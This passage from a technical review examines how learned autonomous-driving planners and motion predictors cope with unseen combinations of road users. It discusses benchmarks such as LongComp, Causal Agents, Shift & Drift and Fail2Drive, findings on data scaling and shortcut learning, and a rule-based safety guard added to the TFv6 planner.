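In the interactive scenes, the hybrid's scores gradually fell when it simulated the suggestions more than one second ahead. The researchers blame the first step, because the predicted cars never react, which makes many safe manoeuvres look dangerous.

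The gains were smaller on established tests. On nuPlan's ordinary scenes, the hybrid scored 92.5 and PDM alone 92.1. interPlan adds 80 hand-designed situations in eight categories to nuPlan, to test planners outside routine driving. On interPlan, PDM scored 41.7, the self-play planner 42.1 and the hybrid 43.2. With only 80 scenes, those differences could easily be due to chance.

### Road users without a kind

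Changing how drivers behave does not create a new combination of road-user types, and several of these planners lacked the inputs needed to identify one. GIGAFLOW's network receives each road user's size, position and movement, but not its type. Sisask and colleagues left out the type because the perception system on their real vehicle does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. Kurzer and colleagues represented traffic only by the times at which each patch of road is occupied.

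A network can often recognise a pedestrian from its size and speed, but an ambulance is about the same size as a delivery van. These planners treat an ambulance and a police car as any two vehicles, so the combination is hardly new to them. They can avoid hitting the ambulance, but they cannot learn to give it priority over a van that moves in the same way.

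## Recorded traffic split so that combinations are new

Recordings show what real drivers, cyclists and pedestrians did, whereas traffic in a simulator behaves as someone programmed or trained it to. Researchers can't add an ambulance to a recording and know how everyone would have reacted, but they can keep every case of a certain combination out of the training data, so that the combination is new to the model in the test.

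Most studies of this kind test prediction. The model receives a map and about a second of movement, then predicts a road user's path over the next several seconds. Its error is the distance between the predicted and recorded paths, so these are open-loop tests.

### Sorting cases by two features

Suppose researchers sort each case by what a car is doing and by the traffic around it. They could then divide the cases like this:

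| | Car ahead | Car crossing from the left | Pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight on | training | training | training |
| Turning left | training | test | training |
| Slowing for a stop sign | training | training | test |

The training set contains left turns and cars crossing from the left, but never both in one case. A model that predicts the test cases as well as the familiar ones has combined what it learned separately. Moving the whole "turning left" row to the test set would make the test harder, because the training set would contain no left turns.

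*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method in which one function describes each recording and another uses the descriptions to decide which recordings to hold out. The method needs no new data, and the training and test recordings have the same format and quality. An earlier example, *SafeShift* (2023), sorted Waymo's recordings by a single safety score. This produces a harder test set, but holding out a pairing requires describing each recording by at least two features.

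### How LongComp builds its two splits

*LongComp* uses two features, which Stoler and colleagues call the "ego" context and the "social" context. Here "ego" means the road user whose path the model must predict, which may be a pedestrian or someone else's car. The paper uses about 500,000 trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as its cases.

The ego context covers the road user's own movement and surroundings, such as its speed, its lane, whether it is speeding, and its distance from a stop sign or crosswalk. The social context covers nearby traffic, including the closest moving road user in each relative position (ahead, behind, crossing from the left and so on), how fast it and the ego road user are approaching each other, and how far apart in time they would reach the point where their paths come closest.

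These descriptions contain 346 and 1,443 numbers. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces each description to 16 numbers. K-means, a standard grouping method, then sorts the results into 11 clusters for each context. Stoler and colleagues do this separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so each kind of road user has 11 × 11 = 121 possible cluster pairings. They use only the first 1.1 seconds of each trajectory, so the clusters contain no information from the 8 seconds that the model has to predict.

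To choose what to hold out, they measured how far each road user's later positions were from a simple extrapolation of its current motion. They removed the ego context and the social context with the largest errors from training, then those with the next largest, until the test set was large enough. In the resulting open-world split, every test case has at least one new context. For the closed-world split, they returned half of each removed context's pairings to training, so the test pairings are new but the individual contexts are not.

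The model was a small version of Motion Transformer (MTR), a well-known prediction network. It outputs six possible paths for each case, and the score uses the one closest to the recording. In the table, each arrow points from the error on familiar pairings to the error on new ones.

| Error in metres | Closed-world | Open-world |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the path | 2.11 → 2.11 (+0.2%) | 1.97 → 2.12 (+7.8%) |
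| At the end of the path | 4.63 → 4.99 (+7.8%) | 4.33 → 5.15 (+19.0%) |
| At the end, with a penalty for low confidence | 5.12 → 5.47 (+6.9%) | 4.82 → 5.65 (+17.4%) |
| Average increase | 5.0% | 14.7% |

New pairings of familiar contexts therefore raised error about a third as much as new contexts did. Difficulty does not easily explain the difference, because both test sets were about 20% harder than their familiar counterparts by the extrapolation measure. Stoler and colleagues also averaged the errors across difficulty classes to keep the many easy cases from dominating. Some of the 5.0% increase may still come from harder cases, since the researchers did not train a comparison model on the missing pairings.

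### What counts as a new pairing

The closed-world result is encouraging, but it does not quite concern new combinations of road users. All the neighbours belong to one context, and a mixture that never occurred in training still counts as familiar if its description falls into a familiar cluster. The descriptions also distinguish only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so this method could not hold out the combination of an ambulance and a police car.

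The clusters are statistical groups, and none corresponds to a legal category such as "traffic to which this driver must give way". "Crossing" is one property among the 1,443 numbers. The clusters also overlap somewhat, scoring between 0.31 and 0.50 on a common measure of separation where 1 means perfectly distinct groups. A test case near the edge of its cluster may therefore closely resemble a training case in the next one. The split also assigns individual road users instead of whole scenes, so one recording can supply both a training case and a test case. All of this probably makes the test easier than it sounds.

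An average can also hide the errors that matter most. The closed-world error at the end of the path rose by 36 centimetres, which could mean that every prediction was that much worse, or that one in 50 was 18 metres worse and the rest were unchanged. Scoring the best of six paths is lenient. If five paths show a car driving on and one shows it stopping, the model still scores well when the car stops, because the penalty for low confidence adds at most one metre to the error.

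Predicting a path also differs from deciding to yield. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, planners with perfect forecasts drove no better.

### A network built from modules

Stoler and colleagues made two additions to MTR to help it with new cases. The first is a modular network with three layers, each containing 12 small networks, or modules. A "gating" network uses the 16-number summaries of the two contexts to set how strongly each module's output feeds into each module of the next layer. They hope that modules which proved useful for left turns and modules which proved useful for crossing cars can work together when a left turn and a crossing car first occur together.

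The second addition is a difficulty-prediction head, a small output layer that estimates how far off simple extrapolation would be after two, four and six seconds. Training the network to make these estimates encourages it to distinguish routine cases from cases where someone is about to turn or brake.

With both additions, the reported gaps fell from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed world and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open world. The lower figures compare the improved model's error on new pairings with the plain model's error on familiar ones. But the improved model also had lower error on familiar pairings, by 4.0% in the closed world and 1.2% in the open world. Measured against its own error on familiar pairings, its gap is about 7.2% in the closed world, up from 5.0%, and about 12.8% in the open world, down from 14.7%.

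The additions reduced errors on new pairings, but in the closed world they reduced errors on familiar pairings even more. The predictor improved, but there is no clear evidence that it became better at recombining what it had learned.

Tests of each addition on its own support this reading. In the closed world, the modules alone cut the error at the end of the path from 4.99 to 4.94 metres, the difficulty head alone cut it to 4.85, and both together cut it to 4.84. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the difficulty head, which is unrelated to combining modules. In the open world, neither addition helped much alone (5.13 and 5.17 metres, against 5.15 for the plain model), but together they cut the error to 5.01. Stoler and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

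### Whether more data closes the gap

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that enough ordinary driving data will teach a model to handle new combinations without any special design. The evidence comes from ONE-Drive, a collection of about 4 million driving examples totaling about 30,000 hours. The network takes camera and lidar data and plans the ego vehicle's path, so this is closer to a test of driving than *LongComp* is.

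They sorted the examples into 23 types of scenario and kept two of them out of training. One was steering around an obstacle at highway speed (HIGHWAY_NUDGE_OBS), and the other was waiting to turn (WAIT_TURN). The remaining 21 types included fast driving, steering around obstacles at low speed, turning, and queuing at red lights. If the network could combine these skills, it should be able to plan for both missing types.

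After training on 50,000 examples, the network planned paths further from the human driver's in the two scenario types missing from training than in similar familiar ones. The difference shrank quickly with 0.7 million and then 2 million examples, and for the highway obstacles the error fell below that of the familiar scenarios. Zheng and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation.

That reading is reasonable, but it rests on only two scenario types, and the researchers chose the familiar scenarios for the comparison. A fairer comparison would use a network that had also trained on the missing types. Zheng and colleagues did train one, with 2 million examples, but they show its results only as a few pictures of planned paths. The test was also open-loop, so nobody knows whether the vehicle would have got past the obstacle.

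The held-out combinations mostly concern what the ego vehicle is doing. Zheng and colleagues explain waiting to turn as turning plus queuing at a red light, rather than as giving way to oncoming traffic. A network could therefore get it right by stopping behind the car in front, without learning anything about priority.

Their other results show why more data may not be enough. In open-loop tests, the error fell by about 12% each time the training set doubled. In 100 closed-loop scenes, the scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. The score for following traffic rules rose unevenly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that imitation never trains the network on the rules directly, so it has to infer them from what drivers do.

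Adding the right examples was much more efficient. For one weak scenario type, joining a main road from a side road, increasing the number of examples from 643 to 1,485 while keeping the total size of the training set the same reduced the error by 17%. A developer who knows which combination is missing can therefore reduce the error substantially by adding a few hundred recordings of it, although the combination is then no longer unseen.

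Later results on scale are more encouraging for closed-loop driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenes kept falling as they used more training compute. A scene counted as failed if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

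The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues increased only the amount of data and used camera and lidar input, while Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo increased model size and data together and gave the model the positions of other road users. The Waymo team also did not hold out any combinations of road users from training, so their study shows that larger models drive better across varied scenes, but those scenes may not include new combinations.

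Two studies suggest that the variety of training data matters more than its volume. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) tested delivery-style robots on pavements in four countries. Doubling the number of places in the training data cut navigation errors by about 15%, while adding more data from the same places soon stopped helping. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divided driving data into domains, estimated how much each one improved the planner's score, and added data where the expected gain was largest. This method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data. Neither study tested unseen combinations of road users, but both fit the theory described earlier, in which the variety of the training scenes determines what a model can learn about each part.

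### Deleting road users who don't matter

Researchers can also make a new combination by removing a road user from a recording. If a parked car has no influence on the driver, the correct path is the same without it. The edited scene probably never occurred in training, but the researcher still knows the correct path.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark based on this idea. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the driver of the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers then deleted all the others and reran several prediction models to predict the car's path.

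For a model called MultiPath++, the average error rose only slightly, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction, or 37.5% of the original average error. The error fell in 43% of the scenes, which offset most of the increases elsewhere. Across all the models, the average size of the change was between 25% and 38%. The error changed by less than 10 centimetres in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few, and some changes were as large as 8 metres. In one scene, the model stopped predicting the right turn that the driver went on to make. *LongComp* reports only averages, so its results could include similar changes that readers can't see.

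The models did distinguish relevant road users from irrelevant ones to some extent. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051. But deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes were rare in training, and that the models partly used other vehicles to infer where the road was, even though they were given a map.

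Some of these changes may have been justified. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that people labelled the road users one at a time, but the test removes them in groups. If two pedestrians block the same path, the car can go only if both are removed, so a labeller considering each one separately could mark both as irrelevant.

Newer models still react to irrelevant road users. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletion test and found typical changes of 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for a model called EDA. These are lower than the 2022 figures, but the models and training data differ, so the difference does not reliably measure progress.

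They also trained another model, QEANet, five times on the same data with different random starting values, and checked which neighbours improved each copy's predictions. The copies agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. A model that had learned who matters in traffic should not depend so much on its starting values. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's shortcut experiments, too, nearly identical training could produce very different behaviour on new combinations.

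*ControlledShifts* combines deletion with a split. Navarro and colleagues held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, then deleted those road users for the test. MTR's error at the end of the path rose by 21%, but the error of a simple baseline that receives neither the map nor the other road users also rose, by 12%. The deletions could not have affected that baseline, so its increase must come from the held-out scenes, and much of MTR's increase may too.

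Removing road users affects driving as well as prediction. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the surrounding vehicles from 10,000 scenes and let learned planners drive in closed loop. The planners drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although the task should have become easier. The effect was smaller for planners trained on more data. The planners had apparently learned to use other vehicles as a cue for where to drive, which can mislead them whenever the mix of traffic changes.

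Jeon and colleagues also used a simple classifier to read the networks' internal activity before collisions. They found that information about the vehicle a network was about to hit became strong only in the last second, which was too late to yield.

### Testing planners on drone recordings

In the most demanding recent test, planners trained in one set of cities drive in others "zero-shot", meaning with no training on the new recordings. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts drone footage from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenes for nuPlan. Because the drones film from above, no road user hides another, so a planner that leaves the recorded path still meets everyone who was there. The scenes contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than the planners' training data from North America and Singapore.

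The table shows scores when the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Progress is the distance covered compared with the recorded driver's.

| Planner | How it decides | Score on nuPlan's own scenes | Score on drone scenes | Drone scenes without an at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.3% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.3% | 50% |
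| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.9% | 49% |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89.0% | 39% |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.0% | 36% |
| Recorded human driver | replay | 96.4 | 90.7 | 100.0% | 99% |

In familiar places, the five planners score within ten points of one another. In the new cities, all five scores drop by more than 20 points, and those of the planners that rely on imitation drop the most. Canevaro and colleagues think CaRL did best because reinforcement learning rewarded it for making safe progress instead of for driving like local drivers, and gave it practice at recovering from mistakes.

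CaRL scored higher than PDM-Closed mainly because it kept moving, not because it yielded better. The two avoided at-fault collisions exactly as often. When IDM drove the other cars, CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in 84% of scenes and PDM-Closed in 90%. That setting is less trustworthy here, because even the recorded human path avoided them in only 78% of scenes once the cars around it behaved differently.

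Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed several of nuPlan's usual scoring limits, because under those limits the human drivers scored only about 65 on the drone scenes. People in crowded streets leave smaller margins. The minimum time to collision, for example, was cut from 1 second to 0.5. This avoids penalizing normal driving, but it also lets a planner cut closely in front of a cyclist without losing points.

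The new scenes differ from the training data in almost every respect: the number of pedestrians and cyclists, street layouts, local driving habits, and settings such as parking lots and pedestrian areas. The results by city do not separate these causes. PDM-Closed scored lower in Sindelfingen than in San Francisco (27 against 78), while Diffusion Planner scored higher (49 against 37). Canevaro and colleagues leave measuring the separate effects of layout, crowding and local habits to future work, so the share of the drop that comes from unfamiliar mixtures of road users is still unknown.

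## Paired tests that change one thing in a scenario

A paired test changes only one thing, unlike the drone recordings. The system drives the same stretch of road twice in the same simulated traffic, once with a hazard from its training and once with an altered version of that hazard. If it stops for a pedestrian and then hits a deer that crosses at the same spot, the switch from pedestrian to deer is the likely cause.

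The main benchmark of this kind is Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026. It has 100 pairs of routes in one large CARLA town. The routes average 219 metres, short enough for each to contain a single event. The altered routes cover 17 new scenario classes, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on any of them.

The benchmark reports the success rate (SR), the Driving Score (DS) and a combination of the two:

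combined score = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The result lies closer to the lower of the two. A combined score of 0 means that no route counted as a success, even if the vehicle covered most of the distance. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which uses the same routes, defines a successful route as one with no infractions other than driving too slowly or leaving the lane. Under this definition, a vehicle that waits too long and runs out of time fails the route, as does one that hits a pedestrian.

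A pair isolates the change only if everything else stays the same, and CARLA cannot fully guarantee that. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) ran one scenario five times with identical traffic settings and got two different outcomes, with Driving Scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly up to a collision and then diverged. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every route three times, for 300 runs in each half of the benchmark. The 17 classes share those runs, so a typical class has only about 18, and its score is much less certain than the overall score.

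### Results for seven learned systems

Each arrow points from the familiar routes to the altered ones.

| System | Input | Success rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% → 31.4% | 30.3 → 27.5 (−9.1%) |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% → 27.6% | 41.2 → 33.9 (−17.6%) |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% → 46.0% | 52.5 → 48.5 (−7.7%) |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 (−15.1%) |
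| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 (−23.1%) |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 (−16.5%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | true positions | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 (−25.0%) |
| Rule-based expert | true positions | 97.0% → 95.3% | 96.3 → 94.6 (−1.7%) |

Across the seven learned systems, success fell by 22.8% on average and the combined score by 16.3%. These are relative drops, which can be misleading for weak systems.

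Of the learned systems, Orion has the smallest drops in the table, but it failed nearly half of the familiar routes. UniAD's combined score rose by 84% on one group of scenarios, but only from about 7 to 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore based the rest of their analysis on the four systems that scored above 70 on familiar routes.

The expert in the last row is a hand-written program that Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended to handle these very scenarios, so its small loss is little evidence of how well hand-written rules generalise. According to Bulat and colleagues, it avoids obstacles by shifting its route around objects registered with it beforehand. When they tested it on their own scenario, in which a vending machine sticks out into the lane, it touched the machine in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass. The expert's score on Fail2Drive does show that the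 routes are solvable.

### Why the largest drop is hard to interpret

Gerstenecker and colleagues sort the 17 classes into four categories. The table shows how much the combined score changed in each.

| What the altered route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
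| Slowing for an unfamiliar reason | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The third row is encouraging because yielding mostly means slowing down. A system that has learned to slow for a crossing pedestrian or a braking car usually still slows when the trigger changes.

The scores in this row differ sharply from those in the first, but the two rows make different comparisons. In the slowing category, the familiar route contains the familiar form of the same hazard. In three of the four new-behaviour classes, the familiar route is an ordinary road with no hazard, and the altered route adds a complete blockage, a wall or people walking in the lane. The fourth class adds a pedestrian to a construction site, so its altered route also has an extra hazard. The score falls both because the situation is new and because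 it is harder. As in *LogiCity*, no comparison system was trained on the new cases to separate the two effects.

For the irrelevant additions, such as a crowd standing on the pavement, an empty partner route causes no problem because the correct driving is the same in both. (Removing irrelevant road users from recordings, as in the previous section, tests the same ability from the other side.)

An object's unfamiliar appearance does not necessarily make a learned system fail. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects in turn at the same spot beside a road, each reaching half a metre into the lane and leaving about eight metres free. Five learned systems passed 12 of them without contact in every run, the exceptions being a plastic chair and a vending machine. When Fail2Drive put unfamiliar objects where the vehicle had to steer around them, none of the four strongest systems scored above 23.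 So the systems mostly coped with unfamiliar objects they could drive past, but failed when they had to steer around them.

### The cases closest to yielding

These are the classes that bear most directly on giving way, sorted by the kind of novelty:

| Class | Familiar route | Altered route | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstructionPedestrian | a construction site | the same site, with a pedestrian crossing as the vehicle passes | combination |
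| RightOfWay | an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's priority | an ordinary car does so | a familiar kind with a familiar behaviour, not seen together |
| PedestriansOnRoad | no hazard | pedestrians walk ahead in the lane | behaviour |
| Animals | a pedestrian crosses | an animal crosses | kind |
| PedestrianOtherBlocker | a pedestrian steps out from behind a familiar object | the object is unfamiliar | kind of object |
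| ObscuredStop | a clean stop sign | a sign partly covered by snow or stickers | appearance |

ConstructionPedestrian comes closest to an unseen combination, since training contains both construction sites and crossing pedestrians but never a pedestrian who crosses during the overtaking manoeuvre. However, it combines a road user with an obstacle, and none of the 17 classes combines two familiar kinds of road user, such as an ambulance and a police car, for the first time. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not discuss ConstructionPedestrian separately, so its results appear only in the average for new behaviours.

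RightOfWay is the clearest test of what a system has learned about crossing traffic. The ego vehicle has priority at a junction, but another vehicle crosses anyway. In standard CARLA, the crossing vehicle is always an emergency vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often when an ordinary car replaced it, but they give no figures. They conclude that both systems act as if only emergency vehicles would cross when the ego vehicle has priority.

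The way PlanT 2.0 learned helps explain this. *PlanT 2.0* reports that emergency vehicles have their own class in the planner's input, with separate weights in the first layer. The training data came from an earlier rule-based expert, which the researchers modified because it sometimes drove through the junction before the emergency vehicle arrived. In the resulting data, "wait for an emergency vehicle that is about to cross" and "wait for any vehicle that is about to cross" both fit this scenario. The first is a reasonable rule about priority, but it does not stop the planner from driving into a car whose driver breaks the rules. The separate weights may have made this narrower rule easier to learn, as the theory of shared functions suggests, but nobody has tested PlanT 2.0 without them.

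In PedestriansOnRoad, a small group walks along the lane in front of the vehicle, which should follow at a distance or overtake safely. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of cases. It often slowed down, but came too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo builds on a model trained on both images and text, and when it described the scene, it often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. It had evidently learned to follow vehicles, but this skill did not carry over to people on foot. However, the 98.5 comes from a road without any hazard, and a route with a slow car in the same place would have been a fairer comparison.

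Results with animals depended on their shape. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. These errors are mostly recognition failures, so they are weak evidence about whether the systems have learned to yield to whatever is crossing. Covered stop signs made no difference to three of the four systems. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but it still recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line.

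### Failures with perfect perception

Poor recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of road users and still lost 25%, more than any system that relies on cameras. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in front of it but planned to continue at full speed.

The clearest evidence comes from construction sites. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign in the lane, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. The planner had learned to change lanes for cones rather than for any object in its way. This is shortcut learning, with the cones as the misleading cue, and Lippl and Stachenfeld found it in much simpler tasks. TransFuser++ relied on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

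The same three researchers had looked for such shortcuts a few months earlier, when they introduced PlanT 2.0. They edited individual scenes by hand and examined the path and speed the planner proposed. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner planned to swerve as if the site were still in front of the car.

A second edit tests yielding to oncoming traffic, where the car must wait behind an obstacle for a gap before pulling out. PlanT 2.0 waited correctly when the car pointed straight ahead. But when the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees and left the traffic unchanged, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving in all four scenarios tested. The expert in the training data starts turning only when the road is clear, so the planner could use the car's angle, rather than the traffic, as the cue to go. The same shortcut would be dangerous in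 ConstructionPedestrian, where someone steps out after the manoeuvre has begun.

In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 planned to brake before the parked car had moved, probably because it recognised the row of parked cars typical of this CARLA scenario. When the researchers placed the ego vehicle less than six metres from the parked car, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive on at 36 km/h and would have hit it. In training, the parked car had always pulled out before the ego vehicle got that close. A planner can therefore seem to anticipate another car's movement when it has only memorised the scene.

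These edits show how the planner can fail, but not how often it would fail in traffic. *PlanT 2.0* attributes these failures mainly to the training data, in which one expert always solves a small set of scenarios the same way. It recommends more varied obstacles, timings and expert behaviour. This is consistent with the theory described earlier that a model can separate two cues only if they sometimes vary independently.

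The true positions given to PlanT 2.0 include pedestrians only while they are moving, because otherwise the car and a pedestrian could each wait for the other to go. Unless the benchmark changed this filter, the planner receives no information about a group while it is paused in the lane. Some of its collisions in PedestriansOnRoad may therefore result from this missing input rather than from what it learned.

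In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found two such hidden habits in nearly all the leading CARLA systems of the time. The systems got back into their lane by steering towards the next target point on the route, and they slowed down by averaging possible movements. If a system is unsure whether the car will travel eight metres in the next second or stay where it is, it may predict four metres. The car then slows down as though it were giving way, although the system has not chosen to wait.

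### Newer learned systems

Scores on Fail2Drive have risen since April, but the gap has hardly closed. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list several newer results:

| System | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
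| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The best success rate on altered routes rose from 61.1% to 75.0%. But the two strongest systems on familiar routes, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, still lost about as much on altered routes as the original seven did on average. They drive better on both kinds of route, but there is little sign that their skills carry over better to new situations.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a more specific improvement from further training a system on situations that arise from its own driving, including the moments just before it would have needed rescuing. Success on the altered routes was about 11 points higher than SimLingo's, while results on familiar routes were similar. The trained system also slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, a scenario absent from its training, while SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The researchers suggest that the trained system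 had learned to stop for whatever blocks its path. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that a system can learn a general stopping rule from more varied experience.

Many systems also have trouble giving way in familiar situations. Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark, uses types of scenario that most of these systems trained on, and it scores giving way separately. Of the 16 systems that Ling and colleagues compare, eight succeeded in half of these tests, six did worse and two did better. Nearly all the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests that the test has about ten routes, so small differences between systems are not meaningful. But a system that fails half of the familiar cases has not learned a reliable rule that could carry over to new ones.

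### A guard with written rules

If a network has learned the wrong rule, one remedy is to check its commands against the right one. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues attached such a check to TFv6 without retraining it (*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues had built TFv6 by reducing the differences between the expert and the network that learns from it (*LEAD*, 2026).

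The guard uses what TFv6 already computes: detected objects, a map of the scene from above, radar measurements and the planned path. It then limits the command with five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians who are in the vehicle's way or about to be, and sharp steering at high speed.

Three of the rules work from the highest speed at which the car could still stop in the available distance d, if it brakes at rate a:

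v_stop = √(2 × a × d)

limit = (v_stop − current speed) / v_comfort

The last term, v_comfort, is a constant that scales the result, and the guard keeps the limit between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). Suppose a stop line at a red light is 10 metres away after the safety margin, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The safe speed is then √100 = 10 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and v_comfort is 5, the limit is −0.4. If TFv6 outputs a light throttle of 0.3, the guard changes the command to −0.4 and the car brakes. If TFv6 already brakes harder than that, the guard leaves the command unchanged.

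When several rules apply, the guard uses the strictest limit, which is the minimum from the theory section. A pedestrian who requires braking therefore still requires it whatever other road users are present, provided that TFv6 detects the pedestrian. The guard needs no training on combinations for this.

The table compares TFv6 alone with the guarded version.

| Measure | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
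|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% → 92.3% | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| Driving Score | 90.2 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.0 |
| Combined score | 91.7 → 89.4 | 74.8 → 80.6 |

Success on altered routes rose by 10.6 points, a large gain for five rules that required no training. The figures for TFv6 alone come from the public leaderboard, not a new run alongside the guarded version, but random variation is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The guard also roughly halved the relative drop in the combined score, from 18.4% to 9.8%, though about a quarter of that improvement comes from worse results on familiar routes. On Bench2Drive, where the situations are also familiar, success fell from 99.0% to 94.8% with the guard.

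The drawback is slower driving. The share of routes with minimum-speed violations rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by five to eight points. The Driving Score hardly changed because it penalises both delays and collisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the score is flawed, and Bulat and colleagues found an example that supports this. On a road that parked cars had blocked or made too narrow, SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

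Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with vehicles fell only from 4.7% to 3.3%, which could be chance. A smaller effect would be expected here, because none of the rules specifically covers giving way to crossing vehicles. The obstacle rule checks whether an object is currently in a corridor around the planned path, and an approaching ambulance enters that corridor very late.

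For example, suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the crossing point, driving at 10 metres per second, and an ambulance approaches from the side, 30 metres away at 15 metres per second. Both would reach the crossing point in two seconds. If the corridor extends two metres to each side of the path, the ambulance enters it after 1.87 seconds, when the ego vehicle is 1.3 metres from the crossing point. The guard would brake too late unless TFv6 had already slowed down. The guard also has no rule that gives an ambulance priority over a van.

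TFv6 does not reliably wait for a safe gap when turning left across oncoming traffic. Bulat and colleagues tested this turn as part of a series that varies a scenario until the system fails. In 29 cases the gaps were too short to cross safely, and TFv6 waited in six of them. BridgeDrive waited in three, and the other learned systems in none. The rule-based expert waited in only 13, so the standard for a safe gap may be strict. That standard includes a half-second safety margin, but TFv6 still ranked second overall when the researchers varied the margin between zero and one second.

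The guard also depends on TFv6 to report hazards correctly, although radar can reveal a solid object that the network does not recognise. In one test, radar did this and the car stopped in front of a wall with a picture of a road on it. The guard cannot propose a new path either, so when TFv6 steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, which then ran out of time.

In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a larger system that does include rules for crossing traffic and emergency vehicles. A vision-language model identifies what the situation requires, and hand-built modules called skills carry it out. One skill predicts when other traffic will occupy the planned path and chooses when to go. The driving network can keep steering while the skill controls the speed.

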